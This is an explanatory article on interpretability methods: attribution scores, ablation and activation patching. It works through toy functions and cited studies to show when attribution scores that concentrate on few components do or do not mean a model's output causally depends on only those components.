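# Explanation sparsity and causal sparsity: when attribution scores and causal dependence disagree about which parts of a model matter

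## Background: attribution scores and interventions on a model

Feature attribution methods aim to explain how a trained machine-learning model arrived at a particular output. When a classifier labels a photograph "cat", or a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an attribution method gives each pixel, word or internal part of the network a score for its share in that result. Another common approach is intervention, in which a researcher changes part of the input or network, reruns the model and sees what happens to the output. People tend to read a high score as a prediction that changing that part will change the output, which is often right but can be wrong. Disagreement between scores and interventions matters most when a few parts hold nearly all the score, because people may then conclude that the output depends only on those parts.

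### Models and their components

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one or more numbers. In a language model those numbers are logits, one raw score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An explanation usually concerns a single number, such as the logit for "Rome" or the difference between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".

The function f consists of many smaller functions feeding into one another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats such a network as a causal graph, with the parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Unlike the causal graphs that epidemiologists draw, this one is complete, in that researchers can inspect and alter every step from input to output. Here, a component is any part that a researcher can score or alter. It may be an input feature, a neuron, an attention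 head, a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second network has extracted from the first) or a piece of a weight matrix. A component's activation is its value on a given input.

Most of the relevant work on language models concerns the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and its successors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its layout. The model turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Attention layers then alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel to move information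 between token positions, and its output is the sum of theirs. An MLP layer contains neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A final linear map turns the stream into logits. Removing one head is easy because its output is added to the stream. The model as a whole is far from additive, however, since later layers compute non-linear functions of the stream.

### Four attribution scores

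Researchers designed most attribution scores for input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) also apply to internal components. In the formulas below, xᵢ can stand for a pixel or a neuron's activation.

The simplest score is the gradient:

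∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

It measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. One backward pass through the network yields it for every feature at once. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's actual value:

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small financial model, in which two investments x₁ and x₂ produce a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first accounts for most of the final $115,000. Both rankings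 are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to the current investments, while gradient times input compares them with having invested nothing.

That second kind of comparison needs a reference point, which the literature calls a baseline: an input x′ that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. Gradient times input has a baseline of zero built in. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made the baseline explicit in a method called integrated gradients. It moves the input along a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over the journey, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

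IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient at that point, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

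The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee brought it into wide use for model predictions with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), under the name SHAP. The features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, which in the simplest version means that they keep their actual values while all the others sit at the baseline. The contribution of feature i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the Shapley value averages this over all subsets S that leave out i:

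φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, if the d features are switched on one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. φᵢ is therefore the average change in the output when feature i is switched on. These scores also add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so an exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 features, and software estimates the average from a sample.

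For example, the function f = 2a + b outputs 3 at the input a = b = 1 and 0 at the baseline a = b = 0.

| Score | For a | For b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |
| Shapley value | average of 2 (a arrives first) and 3 − 1 = 2 (a arrives second) = 2 | average of 1 (b arrives first) and 3 − 2 = 1 (b arrives second) = 1 |

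All four scores agree, for two separate reasons. Three of them agree because the function is additive and its slope is the same everywhere. The effect of a doesn't depend on b, so the order in which the features are added makes no difference, and the constant slope means that it doesn't matter where along the line a method measures the gradient. The plain gradient matches the other three only because both inputs equal 1. At a = 1, b = 5, it would still give 2 and 1, while the others would give 2 and 5.

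When a function is not additive, attribution methods can give different scores even if the function is very simple. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so it assigns x₁ the whole output of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is changed from its baseline to its input value, and each feature is second in half of the possible orders. They consider it "somewhat subjective" which result to prefer.

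### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's value and reruns the model. Its effect is the original output minus the new one. For f = 2a + b at a = b = 1, the output is 3. Setting a to zero lowers it by 2, setting b to zero lowers it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 3, the sum of the separate effects. Every score in the table therefore predicts every ablation exactly. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients and single-feature ablation can match the effect of removing every set of features only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

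The procedure is much the same in a transformer. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the output of an attention layer as a sum over heads, each multiplied by a gate ξ that equals 1 in normal operation. Setting one gate to 0 removes that head's term from the sum. The weights don't change, and all downstream components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

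What to write in place of the old value is a real choice, because a head or neuron has no natural "off" position. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation writes in zero.
- Mean ablation writes in the component's average over some set of inputs.
- Resampled ablation writes in the value the component took on another input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. A head whose output stays near a constant may supply later layers with that constant on every input, and zeroing the head removes the constant along with everything else. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and a deviation specific to the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

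The choice of replacement value changes the measured effect even in the additive example. If a averages 0.5 over the data, mean ablation of a has an effect of 1, half that of zero ablation. Replacing a with its value from another input has an effect of 2 if that input had a = 0 and no effect if it had a = 1, so researchers average over many draws. An attribution and an ablation are comparable only when they use the same reference point. Integrated gradients gives the same result as the ablation if its baseline is set to the same replacement value, while the gradient is 2 in every case.

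The choice of replacement value matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the losses of grammatical accuracy that zero and mean ablation caused in seven language models. In five of them, the two sets of losses were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999), and the average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often lie well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The choice can matter even more when an intervention replaces more of the model. One test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that the paper's method had picked out for a prediction and replaced all the rest. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. When only the picked components were replaced, the result varied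 by just seven points across the three choices.

Activation patching is ablation in which the replacement is the value that the component takes on a second input, which differs from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component, such as the output of one MLP layer, overwritten with its saved value. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the process for the next component. Since both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, a component that handles only those shared facts will take nearly the same value on both, and patching it will have little effect. The method therefore finds only components that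 carry the difference between the two prompts. In the additive example, patching from the input a = 0, b = 1 into a = b = 1 shows an effect of 2 for a and none for b, because b is the same in both inputs.

Patching every component of a large model one at a time takes many runs. Attribution patching, which Zhang and colleagues list among the gradient methods, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the difference between the activations on the two prompts by the gradient. The resulting attribution score approximates the effect of an intervention. The method is closely related to gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline. The estimate is exact for f = 2a + b because the function is linear.

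Researchers often use these tools to look for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out some behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Real circuits are messier, and researchers who publish one typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components that could produce the behaviour.

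### Three meanings of "this feature matters"

Saying that a feature matters may mean that changing it changes the model's output, that it is associated with the target in the data, or that it causes the target in the world. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these meanings by defining when a feature doesn't matter at all in each sense.

Feature j is irrelevant to the model's output if changing it alone never changes the value of f, regardless of how the data are distributed. Irrelevance in the sense of association depends on how the feature Xⱼ and the target Y occur in a population. Xⱼ is marginally irrelevant if knowing it gives no information about Y, and conditionally irrelevant if it gives no further information about Y once all the other features are known. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, calls the conditional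 kind of relevance a feature's incremental predictive value. Xⱼ is causally irrelevant to Y in the world if setting Xⱼ by outside intervention leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

A feature can be relevant by one definition and irrelevant by another. Raskutti and colleagues consider two features that are always equal, X₁ = X₂, a target that equals both, and the model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. X₁ is conditionally irrelevant to the target because it adds no information once X₂ is known. Yet the model's output depends on X₁, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. In another of their examples, X causes M and M causes Y, with M copying X and Y copying M. X is a cause of Y, but it adds no information about Y once M is known. A model that predicts Y by copying M would be perfectly accurate and would ignore X.

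A model can also depend heavily on a feature that does not cause its target. For example, a model that predicts infection from body temperature depends heavily on the temperature reading, but fever is a symptom of infection, and cooling the patient does not remove the infection. A feature that causes the target, one that the target causes, and one that only shares a cause with it can all be equally useful for prediction (*Feature salience*, 2026), so a model's accuracy cannot be used to distinguish them.

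Papers disagree about what the standard attribution scores measure. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods, including gradient methods, compute associational quantities, whereas Raskutti and colleagues class integrated gradients as a measure of the model's function. With a fixed baseline, the formula for integrated gradients favours the second reading, because it depends only on the model, the input and the baseline. The score for a given input is therefore the same whatever population the model is applied to. The Shapley value can be either kind of measure, depending on how it treats absent features. If they are held at a baseline, it measures the model's function. Some versions instead define v(S) as the model's expected output given the observed values of the features in S, which depends on how the features are related in the data.

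Explanation sparsity means, roughly, that attribution scores are concentrated on a few components, and causal sparsity means, roughly, that the output depends on only a few. Both concern the model itself. "Causal" here refers to causes inside the model, which an experimenter can test by changing an activation and rerunning the computation. Whether a feature also causes anything outside the model is a separate question. Associations in the data still matter, because a score that draws on the data can credit a feature for its correlation with other features.

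## Two kinds of sparsity and the inference from one to the other

We can measure explanation sparsity with one count from a list of attribution scores, but causal sparsity needs three counts. This is because "the output depends on this component" can mean different things when components can substitute for each other or cancel each other out.

### Explanation size

Suppose an attribution method gives five components the scores 50, −30, 12, 5 and −3. Their absolute values add up to 100, and the three largest add up to 92. The explanation size, E, is the smallest number of components whose absolute scores add up to at least a chosen share of the total. With a share of 90 percent, E is 3. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from offsetting each other. The signed scores add up to 34, so the first component would hold 147 percent of that total.

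Researchers have measured the same property in other ways. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) fixes the number of items, k, and reports the share of the positive total that comes from the top k. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies the Gini index to the absolute scores. The index is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single component has the whole total. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a measure based on entropy, which is lowest when one component has the whole total.

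These measures all depend only on the values of the scores. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, for images, such measures don't show where the high scores are. Explanation size, E, has the same limit, because shuffling the scores among the components leaves it unchanged. A method that credits the wrong three components therefore gives an explanation just as sparse as a correct one.

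Concentrated attribution scores are common in language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports one set of runs in which the middle half of the scores lay within 0.0003 of zero and the highest reached about 1.2.

### Three causal counts

Before counting causes, an experimenter has to choose an input, an output to explain, a replacement value for each component, and a tolerance ε, the largest change in the output that will be treated as negligible. Let M be the set of all components and, as before, let v(S) be the output when only the components in S keep their values, so the normal output is v(M).

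- A component i is necessary if ablating it alone changes the output by more than the tolerance: |v(M) − v(M∖{i})| > ε. N is the number of necessary components.
- A set S is sufficient if |v(M) − v(T)| ≤ ε for every set T that contains S. Its members preserve the output whichever of the other components the experimenter ablates. K is the size of the smallest sufficient set.
- A component i belongs to the dependence set if |v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)| > ε for at least one set T that leaves i out. It can change the output in some setting of the others, though perhaps not in the intact model. D is the number of components in the dependence set.

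*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) describes when a weight in a language model belongs to the dependence set. A weight is relevant to a behaviour if changing it affects that behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, so a backup can be relevant even if it does nothing while the primary circuit is intact. The number of ablated versions doubles with every component, so nobody can check them all in a large model.

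The counts can change with any of the four choices. Some definitions are stricter about replacement values. For example, *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) requires a sufficient set of input features to preserve the prediction whatever values the remaining features take. The choice of output also matters because, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns, a component that helps the model write fluent text at all will register on almost any measure that depends on the text. A small group of high-scoring components may therefore be generally useful to the model but have no special role in the behaviour under study.

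### How the counts are related

At zero tolerance, N ≤ K ≤ D. The first inequality holds because every sufficient set contains all N necessary components. A set is sufficient only if ablating any combination of components outside it leaves the output unchanged. Ablating a necessary component on its own changes the output, so no necessary component can be outside a sufficient set.

The second inequality holds because a component outside the dependence set cannot change the output in any setting of the other components. Any combination of these outside components can therefore be ablated one at a time without changing the output. This makes the dependence set sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set cannot be larger than it.

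With a positive tolerance, the first argument still works but the second can fail, because many changes that are each too small to count can add up to one that does. Consider

f = 0.9a + 0.001(b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀)

with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1, and a holds 90 percent of the attribution, so E = 1. The causal counts depend heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | N | K | D |
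|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, none of the small components makes a noticeable difference alone, so the dependence set contains only component a. But ablating all hundred of them together makes a difference of 0.1, twice the tolerance, so a sufficient set has to keep fifty of them. A claim that a model is causally sparse means little without a stated tolerance, because at zero tolerance almost any real network would count as dense.

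Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, discuss the same difficulty in neural networks, where a search for harmful combinations can align small disturbances from parts that are barely in use. They doubt that an explanation should have to hold under every such combination, and suggest requiring only that it hold for the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

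Theoretical computer science has close counterparts of N and K for functions of bits. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions*, define the sensitivity of a function at an input as the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. A certificate is a set of bits whose values at that input guarantee the output, and the certificate complexity is the size of the smallest one. Li and Zhang also restate a standard result that helps explain K: a set of bits is a certificate exactly when it contains at least one bit from every combination that changes the output when flipped together.

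One of their functions shows how much the counts can differ. Six bits are arranged in a ring, and the output is 1 if an odd number of neighbouring pairs have both bits at 1. When all six bits are 0, flipping any one of them creates no such pair, so N = 0. Flipping two neighbours creates one such pair and changes the output, so a sufficient set must contain at least one bit from each neighbouring pair. Every second bit is enough, because holding those bits at 0 prevents any pair from having both bits at 1. No smaller set works, because each bit belongs to only two of the six pairs, so K = 3. Flipping any bit changes the output when exactly one of its neighbours is 1, so D = 6.

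### Components that can replace each other

The simplest function that gives all three counts different values is max(a, b) at a = b = 1, with a baseline of 0. Ablating a gives max(0, 1) = 1, and ablating b gives max(1, 0) = 1. The output doesn't change in either case, so both single-ablation scores are 0, neither component is necessary, and N = 0. Keeping a preserves the output whether or not b is present, so {a} is a sufficient set, and so is {b}. The empty set is not sufficient, because max(0, 0) = 0. K is therefore 1. Varying a changes the output when b is 0, and varying b changes it when a is 0, so D = 2.

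The Shapley value gives ½ to each component because whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. These scores show that the function can respond to both components, but not that either would be enough. The single-ablation scores show that removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, though adding them up wrongly suggests that removing both would too. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

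A value of K does not identify a unique set of important components. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in simulated networks built from maps of real neurons, treats such circuits as generally not unique and reports the smallest sizes found, without proof that they are minimal. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four are 1, any two of the first three guarantee the output, so no feature is necessary. Here K = 2 and D = 3.

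Huang and colleagues define a necessary feature as one that belongs to every minimal sufficient set, meaning a set from which no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone, with all the others held fixed, can change the prediction. This test matches the definition of N and makes necessity much easier to establish than sufficiency.

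Experiments on language models suggest that a behaviour can depend heavily on a few components and still need many more to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the connections in four models by attribution and replaced the values of the top 20 with those from a contrasting input. The measure of preserved behaviour fell below 0.1 in all four models. Yet the circuits that could sustain the behaviour by themselves were often large and spread through the model. Because the experiment replaced the 20 connections together, it shows that the group matters but not that any one of them is necessary.

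### Components that cancel each other

In the function a − b + c, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 1. Ablating a gives 0, ablating b gives 2 and ablating c gives 0. Every component is necessary, so N, K and D are all 3.

If we ablate two components at once and keep only a, the output is 1, the same as the full model's. Keeping only c also gives 1. In each case, the two removed components have opposite effects, so removing them together changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only these joint ablations would conclude that the function depends on one component, and could equally well name a or c as that component.

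A sufficient set must therefore preserve the output under every combination of ablations outside the set. The set {a} fails because restoring b alone turns the output into 0. If the definition required only that the output stay the same when everything else is removed at once, the smallest sufficient set would have one member although three components are necessary, and the inequality N ≤ K would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues also adopt the stricter requirement, so that two parts that can be ablated together but not separately both count as causally important.

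Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the weaker requirement can make an automated search return more components than necessary. Three components of a toy network compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, leaving x₂. Removing any one of the three components breaks the circuit, so a search that removes components one at a time will stop and report all three, although the first component alone is enough. They prove that a greedy search avoids this error if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. The definition of a sufficient set used here meets that condition, since any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. The greedy search may still miss the smallest set, because there can be several minimal sets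 of different sizes.

The weaker requirement is nonetheless widespread. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines circuit discovery as a search for a sparse subnetwork that recovers the model's performance when everything outside it is ablated. Chang and Bergen used a similar test to look for subsets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone when the other weights being searched are set to zero. In the language model Pythia 1B, they found a subset whose token-by-token losses had a correlation of 0.987 with those of true two-word statistics. The same search reached 0.986 in a version of the model with random weights everywhere except in the maps between tokens and vectors. The trained maps supplied much of the information in both cases, but the second result means that a search can assemble a behaviour from weights that were never trained.

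### Scores and counts side by side

The table compares the counts at zero tolerance with exact Shapley values. The last row uses another classifier from Huang and colleagues. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, if x₁ and x₄ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. The input is (0, 1, 0, 0), the output is 0, and ablating a feature means flipping it.

| Function | Shapley values | E | N | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
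| 2a + b | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| max(a, b) | ½, ½ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a − b + c | 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier with three rules | −½, ⅙, −⅙, −½ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

E equals D in every row only because these functions are small and have fairly even scores. In the example with 101 components, E is 1 and D is 101 at the same tolerance of zero.

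The last row is also relevant to a dispute about Shapley values. Its minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₄}. The feature x₂ is in neither set, but its absolute score is as large as that of x₃. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which a feature outside every minimal sufficient set has the largest absolute score, and concludes that Shapley values give misleading information about importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports the opposite error, in which a feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient set scores exactly 0.

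The first objection is sound if "important" means helping to guarantee this prediction, but weaker if it means being able to affect the model's output at all. In the classifier above, x₂ decides the output whenever x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 0, so it belongs to the dependence set and its non-zero score reflects this dependence. A score of 0 for a feature that can change the output is harder to defend under either meaning.

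### Other meanings of sparsity

Activation sparsity means that few components have non-zero values on a given input. An inactive component can still matter. For example, the function 1 − a outputs 1 at a = 0, and replacing a with an average of 0.5 halves the output. An active component may also have no effect because later layers suppress it. Bushnaq and colleagues measured activity and causal importance separately in a 67-million-parameter language model after splitting its weight matrices into 9,972 working pieces. They estimated that an average of 205 pieces, or 2.1 percent, were causally important at each token position, and they expect more than that to interact with the activations.

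Sparse inputs can also produce sparse scores, regardless of the model. Integrated gradients and the baseline version of the Shapley value both give a feature a score of 0 if it equals its baseline value. Most of a typical image of a handwritten digit is black, so with a black baseline the scores will be concentrated on the pen strokes, even if turning a background pixel white would change the model's output a lot. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* notes that ordinary models can look sparse on such data for this reason, so it also measures the improvement in sparsity over an ordinary model.

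Weight sparsity means that few of the model's weights are non-zero. It is a property of the whole model, while E, N, K and D can change from one input to the next. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large loan because the applicant has no credit history. The model may use dozens of features, but this one outweighs the rest. The paper measures how many features must move between the applicant's values and typical values to flip the decision, and the average was below about three for most trained classifiers. One version of the measure starts with a typical applicant and restores the real applicant's values until the decision flips. The remaining features stay at their typical values, so this version applies the weaker test of sufficiency.

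A list of features may be short for reasons unrelated to the model. Sun and colleagues cite the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) puts the limit for a useful explanation at around nine features. Software that displays only the top ten scores produces a short list even if a thousand components share the total equally, in which case the list holds 1 percent of the total and E is 900.

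### From few high scores to few causes

The inference from explanation sparsity to causal sparsity is valid for an additive function. Suppose each score is exactly the change in output caused by ablating that component, whatever the state of the others. Let A be the total of the absolute scores, and let S be the E components that hold at least 90 percent of it. Ablating any combination of the remaining components changes the output by the sum of their scores, which cannot exceed 0.1A. S is therefore sufficient at a tolerance of 0.1A, so K ≤ E.

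Neural networks are not additive, so the inference can fail badly. *reward-lens* (2026) compared attribution scores with patching effects in reward models, networks that rate a language model's answers. Each model had an attention layer and an MLP layer at each of 32 depths, for a total of 64 components. MLP layers near the output dominated the scores but had almost no effect when patched. Components near the input had the largest effects but unremarkable scores. In one comparison, the rank correlation between score and effect was 0.125, too weak to distinguish from chance with 64 components.

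Four premises would close the gap between high scores and causes, and the following sections test them in this order:

1. The score reflects the model's response to intervention, and not correlations in the data.
2. A local or averaged score tracks the effect of a finite change, such as an ablation.
3. Effects measured one component at a time reveal the effects of changing several together.
4. The scored units and their connections are the ones the model uses.

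The first premise is doubtful for scores that use the data, such as some versions of the Shapley value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley-based scores introduces further complications, including a need for causal reasoning.

The second premise can hold for the ranking of components and fail for the size of their effects. *FlyHack* (2026) replaced 604 connections one at a time in a visual model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons, then compared the results with two kinds of attribution score. The scores ranked the important connections highly for every replacement value tested, but their sizes were meaningful only for the kind of replacement they were designed to estimate. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) stopped using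 gradient scores to identify the important parts of a network, arguing that these scores often approximate causal importance poorly. They instead defined a part as more important the less it can be ablated without changing the network's output.

The third premise may fail when components are redundant. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort sequences of numbers and identified components that had large gradients but little effect when ablated individually. Removing one of them reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye calls this a fourteenfold difference, but that overstates the interaction because it compares a joint loss with a single one. Two separate losses would already add up to about 6 points. Even so, single ablations revealed little of the group's importance, and in this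 case the high gradient scores were a better guide to it.

The fourth premise concerns the choice of units, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues use an artificial decomposition to show what can go wrong. For every training input, the decomposition includes a piece of weight matrix that reproduces the model's output on that input by itself. One last piece makes all the pieces sum to the original weights. If an experimenter removes all the other pieces at once, a single piece is enough for any training input, so the model appears as sparse as possible. But the pieces are only a lookup table of the training data and don't reflect how the model computes its outputs. Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations rules out this decomposition, because the pieces made for other inputs interfere when only some of them are removed. Conventional units can also mislead, though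 less severely. In the 67-million-parameter model, the pieces that carried out attention typically spanned several heads, so scores for individual heads would split one computation among several units.

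## Correlated inputs: scores that reflect the data and not the model

Features in real data are often correlated, and some attribution scores depend on these correlations. Such a score can be high for a feature the model ignores, or zero for one it relies on. Either error violates the first premise, that a score reflects how the model responds to intervention. Both errors occur even in models simple enough to check by hand.

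### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

The model f = x₁ takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and ignores x₂. Both inputs are standard normal, with correlation ρ. The Shapley value depends on v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. Researchers fill in the absent features in two main ways.

The conditional version, also called observational, averages the output over data points that share the values of the features in S. If S contains only x₂, this average is the best guess of x₁ from x₂, which for standard normal variables is ρx₂. The four values are therefore

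v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = x₁, v({2}) = ρx₂, v({1, 2}) = x₁

Each feature comes first in half of the possible orders, so

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({1})] = ½ρx₂

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = x₁ − ½ρx₂

With ρ = 0.9 and x₁ = x₂ = 1, the unused feature scores 0.45 and the used feature scores 0.55. At a share of 90 percent, the explanation size E is 2, although N, K and D are all 1.

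The interventional version keeps the features in S at their values and draws the others from the data without regard to those values. Fixing x₂ then gives no information about x₁, so v({2}) = 0. The scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which is what an experimenter would find by changing each input and rerunning the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which equals the effect of mean ablation.

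Conditional scores can also miss a feature that the model needs. Take f = x₁ − x₂ with the same correlation of 0.9, at the input x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 1.1. The output is −0.2. Given x₁ alone, the expected output is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and given x₂ alone it is 0.99 − 1.1 = −0.11. The score of x₁ is then

φ₁ = ½(0.09 − 0) + ½(−0.2 + 0.11) = 0

and x₂ gets the whole −0.2. The explanation is as sparse as possible, with E = 1. Yet setting x₁ to its average of 0 moves the output from −0.2 to −1.1, and setting x₂ to 0 moves it to 0.9, so both features are necessary. The function is additive, but the earlier proof that K ≤ E for additive functions doesn't apply, because it assumed that each score equals the effect of an ablation.

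### The dispute over unused features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is correct. Their example is the model f = x₁ with two binary features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the conditional scores split this difference equally between x₁, which the model uses, and x₂, which it doesn't.

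Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Two features in the world may share a cause, so that observing one gives information about the other, but an experimenter can set one input to the algorithm and leave the other alone. The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output, which is true by construction. The paper that introduced SHAP had defined v(S) conditionally but approximated it with the interventional average, because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was the correct quantity, and that attempts to estimate the conditional average more accurately were a mistake.

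The paper also reports experiments on linear models in which interventional scores came closer to each feature's true contribution. These experiments add little to the argument because the paper defines the true contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the formula for the interventional score.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. Fitting set seven of the ten coefficients to zero, but the conditional scores of those seven features were not zero.

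The problem gets worse when data are sparse. Suppose each of a patient's ten measurements is unique in the dataset, as is likely for precise continuous values. Any one of them then identifies the patient, so the first feature in an order receives the entire difference from the average output, and the rest receive nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, so E is 9 at a share of 90 percent, whatever the model computes. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose this. They recommend holding absent features at a baseline.

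Critics object that interventional scores evaluate the model on impossible inputs. In the example with ρ = 0.9, real data points with x₁ = 1 have x₂ values around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The interventional version may pair x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, which is more than four standard deviations away. This is harmless for f = x₁, but a neural network's training data may not have included similar pairs, and its output on them may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

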